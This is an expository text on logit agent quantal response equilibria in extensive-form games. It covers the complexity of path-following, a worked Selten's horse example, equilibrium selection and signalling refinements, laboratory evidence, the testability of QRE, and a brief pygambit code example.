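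Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani (2010), in *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions*, proved that several methods for games face this harder problem. The main one is John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's linear tracing procedure, which starts from a simple game with an obvious solution, gradually blends its payoffs into those of the game of interest, and follows the equilibrium. Finding the equilibrium it selects is PSPACE-complete even with two players. The same is true of the equilibria found by three related path-following algorithms, two of which follow the same homotopy, and by the Lemke-Howson algorithm, a classic method for two-player games.

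The logit path is not on their list. They say their results suggest that the hardness of homotopy methods is a "general principle", but they leave a general theorem as an open problem and name an obstacle to proving one. Their proofs build games in which blending the payoffs forces the equilibrium to retrace a given line of arrows. The logit path keeps the payoffs fixed and reduces the noise, so a hardness proof for it would need a different construction. Turocy drew an analogy between the logit path and the tracing procedure in 2005, which makes a similar result plausible but does not prove it. The established results do imply that reaching the end of the logit path is at least as hard as finding some equilibrium.

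Goldberg and colleagues also show that the linear tracing procedure can reverse direction a number of times that grows exponentially with the size of the game. A logit path that did this would have exponentially many turning points, and no reduction in the time per step would compensate for them. Their theorem doesn't show that such logit paths exist.

Finding a more refined equilibrium is not always harder. In *On Existence and Computational Complexity of Quasi-strict Equilibria*, Hansen and Nie (2026) prove that finding a quasi-strict equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete, as is finding any Nash equilibrium. A quasi-strict equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which players use all of their best responses with positive probability. The extra difficulty in Goldberg and colleagues' results comes from requiring the equilibrium at the end of one particular path.

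All of these results concern the worst case, and their proofs use games whose payoffs encode computer circuits. Bland and Turocy argue that the games people actually study are usually small or have a helpful structure, and that even exponential growth can be slow enough not to matter at those sizes.

Anyone can quickly check whether a profile solves the logit equations, but there is no obvious short proof that it lies on the principal branch. This matters in everyday use because a person who doubts that a program stayed on the branch has to trace it again, preferably with shorter steps.

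## A worked example with Selten's horse

Selten's horse is small enough that a short calculation can follow the whole path. Player 1 chooses D or C, player 2 chooses d or c after C, and player 3 chooses L or R after D or d without knowing which was played. In every sequential equilibrium, player 1 chooses C and player 2 chooses c. The equilibria differ in player 3's belief and in how often player 3 would choose L, and the path must end at one of them.

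### Four equations and one unknown

As before, x, y and z are the probabilities of D, d and L, and μ is player 3's belief in D. In each of the first three equations below, the left side is the logarithm of the odds of an action, and the right side is λ times its payoff advantage:

- ln(x/(1 − x)) = λ(3z − (1 − y) − 4yz)
- ln(y/(1 − y)) = λ(4z − 1)
- ln(z/(1 − z)) = λ(3μ − 1)
- μ = x/(x + (1 − x)y)

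At λ = 0 the right sides are zero, so every action has probability 1/2. Play then reaches player 3 through D half the time and through C and d a quarter of the time, so player 3 believes with probability 2/3 that player 1 chose D.

For any other λ, searching for z is enough. A guess for z gives y from the second equation, x from the first and μ from the fourth. The third equation then gives the probability that player 3 would choose L in response, and the guess is correct if it equals this probability. At λ = 20, for example, a guess of 0.05 produces a response of 0.02, so it is too high. A guess of 0.04 produces 0.20, so it is too low. Repeatedly halving the interval leads to 0.0465.

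This search can't miss a second solution, because there isn't one. When z rises, d becomes more likely relative to D. To be exact, the logarithm of (1 − x)y/x, the odds that player 3 is at the point after d, rises with z at the rate

λ(1 + 4sy(1 − y)), where s = λ(4z − 1).

Since s is the log-odds of d, the term 4sy(1 − y) is never below −0.9, so the rate is always positive and μ falls as z rises. The left side of the third equation therefore rises with z while the right side falls, so the two sides can be equal at only one value of z. The horse has exactly one AQRE at each λ, and its path has no turning points.

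### From random play to C and c

The table gives solutions of these equations worked out for this example, not published figures.

| λ | D | d | L | Belief in D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.473 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.339 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.278 |
| 8 | 0.014 | 0.040 | 0.151 | 0.261 |
| 10 | 0.0011 | 0.0031 | 0.106 | 0.262 |
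| 20 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 8.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.0465 | 0.283 |
| 100 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴³ | 8.0 × 10⁻⁴³ | 0.0077 | 0.317 |
| 1000 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁴³⁴ | 8.5 × 10⁻⁴³⁴ | 0.00070 | 0.331 |

The path at first moves away from the sequential equilibria, in all of which player 2 chooses c. Against random play, player 1 gets 1.5 from either action, player 2 gets 2 from d and 1 from c, and player 3 gets 4/3 from L and 1/3 from R. So d and L become more common, which makes C attractive to player 1, who gets 4 when C, d and L are played. At λ = 2, player 2 chooses d 89 percent of the time.

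As D becomes rarer and d more common, player 3's belief in D falls. It drops below 1/3 at a λ of about 2.1, after which R is the better action. Player 3 moves towards R, and at a λ of about 6.6 the probability of L falls below 1/4, making c better than d for player 2. By λ = 8, player 2 chooses d only 4 percent of the time. D and d are then both rare mistakes, and player 3's belief depends on which is rarer.

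### Why player 3 cannot simply settle on R

The limit cannot be (C, c, R) with a belief at which R is strictly better than L. If it were, the probability of L would fall exponentially in λ, and for large λ players 1 and 2 could ignore it. Player 1 would then lose 1 by choosing D instead of C, and player 2 would lose 1 by choosing d instead of c. The logit formula makes mistakes with equal losses equally likely, so player 3's belief that player 1 chose D would go to 1/2. But at that belief player 3 gets 1 from L and 1/2 from R, and would switch to L.

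The probability z that player 3 chooses L also can't stay above some positive number as λ grows. Player 1 loses about 1 − 3z by choosing D, and player 2 loses about 1 − 4z by choosing d, so the loss from d is smaller by z. If z stayed above that number, d would become infinitely more likely than D. Player 3 would then be almost certain that play had come through d and would choose R, so z would go to zero.

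The only possibility left is that L disappears slowly enough to keep affecting the odds of the two mistakes. When D and d are both rare, their probabilities are approximately exp(−λ(1 − 3z)) and exp(−λ(1 − 4z)), so d is exp(λz) times as likely as D. That reduces the system to two equations:

μ = 1/(1 + exp(λz)) and ln(z/(1 − z)) = λ(3μ − 1).

If the product λz went to zero, μ would go to 1/2 and player 3 would choose L. If λz grew without limit, μ would go to zero, and the second equation would make z shrink like exp(−λ), so λz would go to zero, a contradiction. So λz must stay between these extremes, and z shrinks like 1/λ. The logarithm of z then grows much more slowly than λ, so dividing the second equation by λ shows that 3μ − 1 goes to zero. In the limit μ = 1/3, which requires exp(λz) = 2, so λz goes to ln 2, or about 0.693.

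The numerical results are consistent with this, as the product λz is 0.93 at λ = 20, 0.77 at λ = 100 and 0.704 at λ = 1000. At λ = 100, the chance of L is less than 1 percent, and it makes the expected payoff from d only 0.0077 higher than that from D. Multiplied by λ, this difference makes d 2.15 times as likely as D, which lowers the belief in D from 1/2 to 0.317.

The limit is therefore the profile (C, c, R) with a belief in D of 1/3. This is the corner where the two line segments meet on the graph of the horse's sequential equilibria. Any belief from 0 to 1/3 supports the same strategies, and the path converges to the highest one.

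### A pure limit that arrives slowly

All three limit strategies are pure, so one might expect the fast convergence that is typical when inferior actions die out. Players 1 and 2 do converge fast: at λ = 20 each makes a mistake less than once in ten million plays. Player 3 does not, because L and R both pay 2/3 in the limit. For large λ,

z ≈ 0.69/λ and μ ≈ 1/3 − (ln λ + 0.37)/(3λ).

The logarithm in the second formula comes from player 3's odds. Player 3 chooses R about λ/0.69 times as often as L only if R's expected payoff is higher by about ln(λ/0.69)/λ, and for that, player 3's belief must differ from 1/3 by a third of this amount. Getting the belief right to six decimal places requires a λ of about 11 million.

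A program that tests for convergence using only the strategies of players 1 and 2 could stop far too early. At λ = 20 their choice probabilities have converged to seven decimal places, but player 3's belief is still off by 0.05. At λ = 1000 the probabilities of D and d underflow, but their logarithms in Turocy's system are about −997.9 and −997.2, and the belief can be calculated from the difference of 0.704.

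### What gets lost in rounding

If we round the answer to (C, c, R) and discard the belief, we keep the correct actions but can't explain why player 3 chooses R. Bayes' rule can't recover the belief from the rounded profile, and even a guess of 0.34 would be too high, since L would then give player 3 an expected payoff of 0.68 and R only 0.66. Along the path, the belief stays below 1/3 once λ exceeds 2.1, so R remains the better action, although its advantage shrinks towards zero as λ goes to infinity.

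Programs that look for Nash equilibria can leave out what a player would do at an information set that is never reached. Gambit includes one that solves the equilibrium conditions as polynomial equations, and its documentation uses the horse as the example. One line of the output has C, c and a probability of 1/4 for L. Another has C and c followed by two zeros where player 3's probabilities should be. Player 3 never moves in that equilibrium, and the line doesn't specify what player 3 would do. A Nash equilibrium also doesn't include beliefs, but the output for a sequential equilibrium has to give the belief at every information set, calculated from the log-probabilities before anything is rounded.

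### The same game with normal-form noise

Neugebauer, Sadrieh and Selten (2025), in *Taming Selten's horse with impulse response*, used Gambit to trace a logit path for this game with the normal-form model, which weights each payoff difference by the chance that the player's choice will affect the outcome. Their path also starts at random play. From λ = 18 onwards, it is close to the set of equilibria in which players 1 and 2 choose C and c and player 3 chooses L with probability at most 1/4. These are the trembling-hand perfect equilibria of the horse.

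Both paths end with C and c, but player 3 behaves very differently along them. Solving the normal-form equations at λ = 20 gives L a probability of 0.22, nearly five times as high as in the AQRE, and a belief in D of only 0.016. This happens because player 3's plan has less effect on their expected payoff as D and d become rare. If both became rare exponentially fast, the plan would have almost no effect and player 3 would choose L half the time, but then player 2 would want to choose d. Along the path, player 2 therefore chooses d with a probability of about 1.1/λ, which gives player 3 just enough incentive to keep the probability of L near 1/4.

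In the limit of the normal-form path, player 3 plays L with probability 1/4 and assigns probability zero to D. These strategies are part of a sequential equilibrium, but only if player 3 assigns probability 1/3 to D. With a belief of zero, player 3 would get 1 from R and 0 from L if called on to move. Taking both the strategies and the beliefs from the normal-form path therefore gives an assessment that is consistent but not sequentially rational.

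Neugebauer and colleagues also had people play the horse, and their subjects stayed near the start of the path. In sessions of more than 100 rounds with changing partners, player 1 chose D about half the time, player 2 chose d 60 to 70 percent of the time, and player 3 chose L about 70 percent of the time. They estimated λ at 1.00 for these sessions. At that value the normal-form equations give 46, 70 and 63 percent, which is fairly close. But the fit may be partly a coincidence. Neugebauer and colleagues suspect that the play wasn't just noise and that player 1 mixed D and C on purpose to keep the other two cooperating, since this pays players 1 and 2 far more than the payoff of 1 they get from C and c.

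### A close relative that can end elsewhere

Cao and Dang plot paths for the horse from their own method, which is closer to the AQRE. As a number t falls from 1 to 0, the player at each information set maximises (1 − t) times the conditional payoff, minus t times a penalty for moving away from a starting mixture. If the starting mixture is uniform, the solution is the logit formula with λ = (1 − t)/t. They stop when t is below 10⁻⁵, where λ is about 100,000.

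They report that their paths for the horse lead to a sequential equilibrium, but it need not be the one the AQRE reaches. In their method, players also expect everyone else to tremble, meaning that each action gets a small extra probability that doesn't depend on its payoff and vanishes as t goes to zero. Suppose D and d receive equal trembles proportional to t. At λ = 100,000 these are about 10⁻⁵, while the logit probability of a mistake that lowers the payoff by 1 is exp(−100,000). The trembles alone would therefore determine player 3's belief, which would put probability 1/2 on D, and player 3 would choose L.

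To bring the belief down to 1/3, player 2 has to choose d deliberately about as often as by trembling. A player this precise does so only if d is almost as good as c, which requires player 3 to choose L with probability close to 1/4. The path then ends at C and c with a belief of 1/3, like the AQRE, but player 3 chooses L a quarter of the time instead of never. If the tremble on d is more than twice the tremble on D, the belief stays below 1/3 even if player 2 never chooses d deliberately, and player 3 chooses R for certain.

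## Which sequential equilibrium the path selects

A game can have many sequential equilibria, but path-following from random play returns only one. McKelvey and Palfrey (1998) proved that in generic games logit AQREs select a unique sequential equilibrium, the one at the end of the principal branch. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) had proved the corresponding result for Nash equilibria in the normal form. Other branches, like the second one in the project game, can end at a different equilibrium.

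### What "generic" leaves out

The branch selects an equilibrium only if it converges as λ grows. It can't keep swinging between two equilibria, because the logit equations use only arithmetic and the exponential function. A theorem that the logician Alex Wilkie proved in the 1990s rules out endless oscillation in sets defined by such equations. Beyond some point on the branch, each probability and each belief therefore only rises, only falls or stays constant, and since it lies between 0 and 1, it has a limit. In Selten's horse, the limit includes one particular belief out of the many that would support the same strategies.

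A statement holds for generic games if the payoffs that violate it form a set of zero volume. Games that violate it would have probability zero if someone drew the payoff at every ending independently from a continuous distribution, but people don't choose payoffs that way. In the symmetric battle of the sexes, for example, the branch runs into a crossing. Adding 0.01 to one person's payoff when the couple attends that person's favourite event removes the crossing, and the branch then leads to both attending that event. Adding 0.01 for the other person instead leads to the other event. The selection is unique on either side of the symmetric game, but it jumps from one equilibrium to the other there.

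Some ties come from the rules of the game rather than from the use of round numbers for payoffs. In a sealed-bid auction, every losing bid gives the bidder a payoff of zero, and in poker, many sequences of play transfer the same chips. Adjusting every payoff separately could break these ties, but the result would no longer be an auction or a poker hand. The branch may still be well behaved in such games, but the generic theorem doesn't guarantee it.

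### The same game in other units

The choice of payoff scale for each player changes AQREs at finite λ, and it can also change the equilibrium at the end of the path. Suppose two players simultaneously choose A or B, with these payoffs:

| | Player 2: A | Player 2: B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: A | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1: B | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Both players want to match, but player 1 prefers A and player 2 prefers B. Let p and q be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 choose A. The logit equations are

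ln(p/(1 − p)) = λ(4q − 1) and ln(q/(1 − q)) = λ(3p − 2).

Against random play, player 1 gains 1 by choosing A and player 2 gains 0.5 by choosing B. Because player 1's incentive is stronger, player 1 moves towards A faster than player 2 moves towards B, which eventually makes A better for player 2 as well. By λ = 1 they choose A with probabilities 0.80 and 0.60, and the path ends with both choosing A.

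Multiplying player 2's payoffs by ten leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged. As λ rises, player 2 quickly settles on B, and player 1 follows. At λ = 0.3, players 1 and 2 choose A with probabilities 0.47 and 0.14, and the path ends with both choosing B. Friedman and Mauersberger, in *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry*, work out which equilibrium the principal branch selects in two-player, two-action coordination games.

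### Extra actions and extra steps

Duplicating an action can also change the selection, even if no rational player would ever use it. *Equilibrium notions and framing effects* (2010) takes up a coordination game from the experimental work of Goeree and Holt, in which the column player also has an outside option:

| | Low | High | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90, 90 | 0, 0 | 160, 40 |
| High | 0, 0 | 180, 180 | 0, 40 |

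Outside gives the column player 40. Whatever the row player does, either Low or High gives at least 60, so Outside is never a best response. With one outside option, the principal branch leads to both players choosing High.

Solving the logit equations again with two identical outside options gives a different branch, which leads to both players choosing Low. A column player who chooses at random now stays outside half the time instead of a third, and the row player gets 160 from Low whenever that happens. Against random play, the row player's payoff from Low therefore rises from 83 to 102.5, while the payoff from High falls from 60 to 45. At λ = 0.01 the row player chooses Low 59 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent with one outside option, which is enough to move the column player towards Low further along the branch.

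The staging of the choice matters for the same reason. If the column player first chooses among Low, High and "outside", and then picks one of the two outside options, the equations for the first step are the same as in the game with a single outside option. The path then selects High again, even though the column player still has the same four final choices.

### Other kinds of noise

Logit is only one way to model payoff-sensitive mistakes. Goeree and colleagues define a broader class, regular quantal response equilibrium, by four conditions on the response of each player's probabilities to payoffs:

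- Every action has positive probability (interiority).
- Small changes in payoffs cause small changes in probabilities (continuity).
- Raising an action's payoff, with the others held fixed, makes it more likely (responsiveness).
- An action with a higher payoff is more likely than one with a lower payoff (monotonicity).

A logit response that is ten times as precise for player 2 as for player 1 meets all four conditions. In the game with A and B, this has the same effect as multiplying player 2's payoffs by ten, so regular noise can lead to either equilibrium. McKelvey and Palfrey's unique selection is therefore a result about one family of responses with a common λ. An analyst who reports the selected equilibrium should also report the payoff units and the game tree.

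### A dominated action that survives

In exceptional games, the selected equilibrium need not satisfy even the refinement of trembling-hand perfection, although it is a limit of play in which everyone makes mistakes. This happened in the entry game when the incumbent could not see the entrant's move. The effect is easy to calculate in a simpler game.

Suppose two players move simultaneously. Player 2 gets 1 from L and 0 from R, whatever player 1 does. Player 1's actions T and B give her the same payoff against L, but T gives her 1 more against R. T therefore weakly dominates B, so a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium gives B probability zero.

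In the AQRE, player 2 chooses R with probability 1/(1 + exp(λ)). That is also player 1's expected gain from choosing T, so

ln(P(T)/P(B)) = λ/(1 + exp(λ)).

The right-hand side starts at zero, peaks at about 0.28 when λ is near 1.3, then falls back towards zero. The probability of T rises from 0.50 to 0.57, then falls to 0.508 at λ = 5 and approaches 1/2 as λ grows. As in the entry game, the probability of the other player's mistake shrinks faster than precision rises. The limit is a sequential equilibrium because T and B are equally good against L, but it isn't trembling-hand perfect.

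In a second example, player 1 can either make a final choice alone or leave it to player 2. The right choice gives both players a payoff of 1 and the wrong one gives both 0, whoever makes it. Leaving the choice to player 2 is weakly dominated, since player 1 could keep control and choose correctly. Yet it can be part of a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, because player 1 may think their own later mistakes are more likely than player 2's.

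To deal with this, Eric van Damme proposed quasi-perfect equilibrium, in which players take account of others' mistakes but ignore any they might make themselves later on. *On the Equivalence Between (Quasi-)Perfect and Sequential Equilibrium* (Pimienta and Shen, 2010) uses the example to show that a perfect equilibrium need not be quasi-perfect. The AQRE has the same problem. Player 1's later agent is exactly as noisy as player 2, so keeping control and giving it up have the same conditional payoff, and each has probability 1/2 at every λ.

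Both examples depend on ties. If T's payoff to player 1 against L were 0.01 higher than B's, the probability of T would go to 1. Lawrence Blume and William Zame proved in 1994 that sequential and perfect equilibria coincide in generic games, and Pimienta and Shen proved that quasi-perfect equilibria coincide with them too. *The algebraic geometry of perfect and sequential equilibrium* extends Blume and Zame's result to a broader solution concept that also covers behaviour outside equilibrium. In a generic game, then, the AQRE limit is sequential, perfect and quasi-perfect. A near-tie can still make convergence slow. With the advantage of 0.01, player 1 would choose B with probability 0.27 at λ = 100.

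### The intuitive criterion

Even with generic payoffs, a game can have several sequential equilibria because players can hold different beliefs at information sets that play never reaches. Economists have studied this mostly in signalling games, where a sender who knows their own type sends a message, and a receiver who sees only the message then acts. When the receiver sees a message that no type was supposed to send, different beliefs about who sent it can support very different equilibria.

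In-Koo Cho and David Kreps proposed the intuitive criterion in 1987 to exclude some of those beliefs. In their best-known example, player 1 is either strong or weak and chooses beer or quiche for breakfast. Player 2 sees the choice and decides whether to challenge player 1 to a duel. *Agnostic Sequential Rationality* (2026) describes one sequential equilibrium in which both types choose beer and another in which both choose quiche. In the quiche equilibrium, the weak type gets 3, which is more than it could get from beer however player 2 responded. So if player 2 unexpectedly sees beer, player 1 must be strong. Player 2 doesn't want to fight a strong opponent, and the strong type would rather have beer if there is no duel, so the quiche equilibrium fails the criterion.

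*An Experimental Analysis of Nash Refinements in Signaling Games* (Banks, Camerer and Porter, 1990) states the general rule for a message m that nobody sends in equilibrium. After seeing m, the receiver should give type t probability zero if t's equilibrium payoff, u*(t), is higher than the most t could get from m, over all responses that would be optimal for the receiver under some belief.

### A game where the path goes the other way

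The principal branch can lead to an equilibrium that fails this test. Suppose a sender is type 1 or type 2 with equal probability and chooses Stay or Go. Stay ends the game and pays either type 4. After Go, the receiver chooses a or b, with these payoffs to the sender and receiver:

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 3, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Type 2 | 0, 0 | 5, 1 |

The receiver wants to choose a against type 1 and b against type 2. In one sequential equilibrium, type 2 goes, type 1 stays and the receiver chooses b. In another, both types stay because the receiver would believe that Go came from type 1 and respond with a.

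That belief fails the intuitive criterion. Type 1 gets 4 from staying and at most 3 from going, whereas type 2 could get 5 from going. A receiver who sees Go should therefore conclude that the sender is type 2 and choose b, and type 2 would then go.

For the logit path, let r be the probability that the receiver chooses a. Going costs type 1 exactly 1 and costs type 2 5r − 1, so the two types go with probabilities

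g₁ = 1/(1 + exp(λ)) and g₂ = 1/(1 + exp(λ(5r − 1))).

The receiver's belief in type 1 is μ = g₁/(g₁ + g₂), and r = 1/(1 + exp(−λ(2μ − 1))). Solving these equations along the principal branch gives:

| λ | Type 1 goes | Type 2 goes | Belief in type 1 | Receiver chooses a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
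| 5 | 0.007 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | almost 1 | 0.993 |

Against random play, going lowers type 1's payoff by only 1 but lowers type 2's by an average of 1.5. Type 1 therefore goes more often, and the receiver starts to favor a. That makes going even worse for type 2, and the path ends with both types staying.

The two disagree because the intuitive criterion depends on whether a type could gain from the message under the most favourable reasonable response, while logit noise depends on how much the type loses given the response it actually expects. Type 1 can never gain by going, but it never loses much either, so its mistakes are more common.

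The size of type 1's loss can change which equilibrium the path selects without affecting the criterion. If type 1's payoff from Go is 2 instead of 3, type 1 still can't gain by going, and the equilibrium in which both types stay still fails the criterion. But against random play, type 1 would now lose more by going than type 2 would. The receiver is then more likely to play b, and the path ends at the equilibrium in which type 2 goes.

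Neither approach is obviously right. The intuitive criterion makes sense if the receiver thinks that surprises are deliberate, since only type 2 has a reason to try one. If surprises are accidents, it makes more sense to ask which type loses less by making them. Stricter refinements in the tradition of strategic stability don't depend on any one pattern of mistakes. For instance, Dilmé (2024), in *Sequentially Stable Outcomes*, requires an outcome to survive every sufficiently small perturbation of behaviour, allowing for slight changes in payoffs. The resulting outcomes pass the standard tests in signalling games. The principal branch provides only one kind of perturbation, so its limit has no such general guarantee.

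### Experiments with signalling games

Laboratory experiments give some idea of which reasoning people follow. Banks and colleagues ran 13 sessions with students and with technical staff at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In each period, six people formed three anonymous pairs at random. The sender learned a type and chose one of three messages, and the receiver then chose one of three actions. Subjects usually played each game for ten periods and earned 25 cents per point, less a fixed 5 dollars.

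Six of the games had two equilibria each, one of which met a stricter refinement than the other. Each concept in the table is stricter than those above it and implies them. The figures are shares of outcomes in periods 6 to 10.

| Stricter and weaker concept | Stricter equilibrium | Weaker equilibrium | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential, Nash | 73% | 22% | 5% |
| Intuitive, sequential | 68% | 3% | 29% |
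| Divine, intuitive | 43% | 10% | 47% |
| Universally divine, divine | 37% | 32% | 31% |
| Never a weak best response, universally divine | 20% | 43% | 37% |
| Stable, never a weak best response | 56% | 6% | 38% |

No refinement predicted well in all of the games, although the second row looks like good support for the intuitive criterion. Because the concepts are nested, the equilibrium in the left-hand column is stable in every row, but its share ranges from 20 to 73 percent.

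In all six games both types should send the same message in equilibrium, but they often didn't, and none of the refinements explains why. In the game that has an intuitive equilibrium and one that is only sequential, 90 percent of type 2 senders chose the intuitive message, compared with 50 percent of type 1 senders. Noise that responds to payoffs accounts for the direction of this gap, because in the intuitive equilibrium sending either of the other messages lowers type 1's payoff by one point and type 2's by three.

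Solving the AQRE equations for the game with λ = 2 per point, a value chosen here for illustration and not an estimate, gives the following comparison:

| | Intuitive message | Other equilibrium's message | Third message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1, observed | 50% | 18% | 32% |
| Type 1, AQRE | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| Type 2, observed | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Type 2, AQRE | 98% | 1% | 1% |

The model correctly predicts the difference between the types but underpredicts how often the third message is sent. As λ rises, the path in this game leads to the intuitive equilibrium, so we can't tell from this result whether subjects were following the intuitive criterion or the logit path.

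Games in which the logit selection and the intuitive criterion disagree are more informative. In 1993, Jordi Brandts and Charles Holt studied how play in such games adjusts from the first rounds onwards. In some of them, early behaviour led subjects towards the equilibrium that fails the intuitive criterion. McKelvey and Palfrey reanalysed data from both groups of experimenters and found that the logit selection predicted the observed patterns, including cases where it conflicted with the criterion. This is the best evidence for the selection as a description of behaviour, but it comes from a few simple games, all with one sender and one receiver.

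### Equivalent trees

Andrew Schotter, Keith Weigelt and Charles Wilson tested whether people play differently when the game tree changes but their strategic options don't. Under the invariance principle, they shouldn't. McKelvey and Palfrey found that the AQRE's predictions matched some of the differences in these experiments. The model implies this kind of difference in the entry game, where the incumbent accepts entry more often if it decides after seeing the entrant move than if it has to commit to a plan beforehand.

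However, a difference in behaviour between two versions of a game isn't enough to confirm the AQRE. Hu and colleagues compare it with a dynamic cognitive hierarchy model, in which players reason only a limited number of steps ahead and don't form an equilibrium. That model also predicts different behaviour when subjects choose a plan in advance instead of deciding move by move. The two models predict effects of different sizes, so an experiment has to measure the size to distinguish them. In the AQRE, it depends on λ and the payoffs.

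### The centipede game

The most detailed numbers come from McKelvey and Palfrey's 1992 centipede experiment. They first explained passing by assuming that a few players are altruists, and in 1998 they examined whether noise could explain it instead. The table below uses the corrected figures from the erratum to the 1998 paper (McKelvey and Palfrey, 2015). Its last column adds a small share of players who always pass, 4 percent in the four-move game and 3 percent in the six-move game.

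| Game and move | Times reached | Observed taking | AQRE | AQRE with some who always pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four moves: 1 | 281 | 0.071 | 0.246 | 0.085 |
| 2 | 261 | 0.383 | 0.315 | 0.314 |
| 3 | 161 | 0.644 | 0.683 | 0.779 |
| 4 | 57 | 0.754 | 0.938 | 0.937 |
| Six moves: 1 | 281 | 0.007 | 0.236 | 0.029 |
| 2 | 279 | 0.065 | 0.252 | 0.057 |
| 3 | 261 | 0.215 | 0.240 | 0.088 |
| 4 | 205 | 0.527 | 0.478 | 0.535 |
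| 5 | 97 | 0.73 | 0.842 | 0.871 |
| 6 | 26 | 0.846 | 0.980 | 0.931 |

The erratum lists an observed rate of 0.527 for both the fourth and fifth moves of the longer game. The figure for the fifth looks like a slip, since 26 of the 97 matches continued, so the rate of stopping was 0.73. The erratum corrects the two-parameter model's predicted probabilities and λ, which were wrong in 1998. James Friedman and Claudio Mezzetti found the errors. The likelihoods were already right, so the ranking of the models didn't change.

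The AQRE captures the main pattern, that taking becomes more common later in the game. It fits much better than random choice, lowering the negative log-likelihood from 527 to 425 in the four-move game and from 797 to 534 in the six-move game. But it predicts far too much taking at the first move, especially in the longer game, where it predicts that 24 percent of players take and fewer than 1 percent did. Noise can explain much of what altruism was supposed to explain, but adding altruists who always pass still improves the fit a lot. This takes one extra parameter and lowers the negative log-likelihood further, to 403 in the four-move game and 454 in the six-move game.

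The estimates of λ are also a problem. They are 1.70 per dollar in the four-move game (range 1.54 to 1.87) and 0.61 in the six-move game (range 0.55 to 0.64). A single λ per dollar therefore doesn't describe both games, even though they differ only in length and in the larger sums at the end. If λ changes this much, it's hard to use an estimate from one game to predict another.

Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey removed one motive for altruism by running a centipede game in which the total payoff stays constant, so passing can't make the pair better off. They again concluded that quantal response equilibrium explained the data better than the other models they compared, including a learning model.

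### Fitting behaviour and choosing an equilibrium

The centipede data support the claim that people behave like an AQRE at some finite λ, with the reservations above. They give little support to the separate claim that the equilibrium reached as λ goes to infinity is the right one to select. In that limit, the first player takes immediately, but in the experiment 7 percent did so in the four-move game and 0.7 percent in the six-move game.

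Moving from one claim to the other requires evidence that λ keeps rising as people gain experience and that their behaviour follows the path as λ rises. Subjects who played Selten's horse for more than a hundred rounds stayed close to the start of the path. Compte (2023) questions the limit on theoretical grounds. One original motivation for quantal response equilibrium was that learning to play an exact best response is hard. In Compte's version, precision rises only until logit play becomes unstable, which in some games happens well before the noise disappears.

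The two claims matter when someone presents the selected equilibrium as the one to expect in practice, but not for computing a sequential equilibrium. The signalling experiments give some support for that prediction, but they don't justify a general rule.

### Can the model fail?

Even a good fit may be weak evidence for quantal response equilibrium. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that in any finite normal-form game, any behaviour that gives every action positive probability is a quantal response equilibrium for some distribution of errors. This remains true if the errors must be independent across actions, or if they must all have the same distribution, as long as both aren't required.

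The result is more surprising when the errors have identical distributions. Goeree and colleagues illustrate this with two actions that pay 1 and 2. Suppose the error on the better action is drawn uniformly from 0 to 20. The error on the worse action is the same number plus 2, wrapping round to the bottom of the range if it would exceed 20. Both errors then have the same distribution, but 90 percent of the time the worse action's error is higher by 2. This outweighs its payoff disadvantage of 1, so the player chooses the worse action 90 percent of the time. A longer range can bring this share arbitrarily close to 100 percent.

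Haile and colleagues argue that a good fit in a single game is uninformative unless the researcher has restricted the errors beforehand. They don't conclude that quantal response equilibrium is wrong. They accept that the usual logit assumption does restrict the errors, because the logit equilibria of a game generally form curves, along which one probability determines all the others. How much this rules out depends on the game, and it may be very little in a symmetric game with two actions per player.

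Goeree and colleagues reply that almost every application assumes independent and identically distributed errors, and that this assumption is enough to make predictions that data can contradict, even without the logit formula. The lopsided matching pennies game shows how the four conditions of regular quantal response equilibrium work. If t and r are again the probabilities of Top and Right, monotonicity means that t is above 1/2 exactly when r is below 0.9, and r is above 1/2 exactly when t is above 1/2.

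If t were 1/2 or less, Column's condition would require r to be 1/2 or less, while Row's would require r to be 0.9 or more, which is impossible. So t must be above 1/2, and r must lie between 0.5 and 0.9. These values fill only a fifth of the square of possible outcomes. If Row chose Top 40 percent of the time in a large sample, no regular quantal response equilibrium could explain it. Testing several games with the same response function narrows the possibilities further.

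Some versions of the model have failed such tests. Haile and colleagues cite experiments by McKelvey, Palfrey and Roberto Weber on asymmetric games with two actions per player. A logit equilibrium with one λ for everyone didn't fit the data, and the experimenters proposed a separate λ for each player. In another matching pennies experiment, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey rejected quantal response equilibrium with independent and identically distributed errors, and could fit the data only after adding a parameter for risk aversion.

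## Running the method in Gambit and checking the answer

Someone who only needs a sequential equilibrium can set aside the question of whether people play this way and let Gambit follow the path. The current release is 17.0.0-beta.1 of 8 September 2026, according to the Gambit Project's *Install* page. With a game tree saved as a file, the whole computation takes a few lines of Python:

```python
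import pygambit as gbt

g = gbt.read_efg("horse.efg")
limit = gbt.nash.logit_solve(g).equilibria[0]
path = gbt.qre.logit_solve_branch(g)
points = gbt.qre.logit_solve_lambda(g, lam=[10, 100, 500])
```

`logit_solve` follows the principal branch and returns only the last point, as an approximation to the limit. `logit_solve_branch` returns every point computed along the way. The user can't choose the values of λ at these points, because the program measures its steps along the curve. `logit_solve_lambda` returns accurate profiles at the values of λ listed in `lam`.

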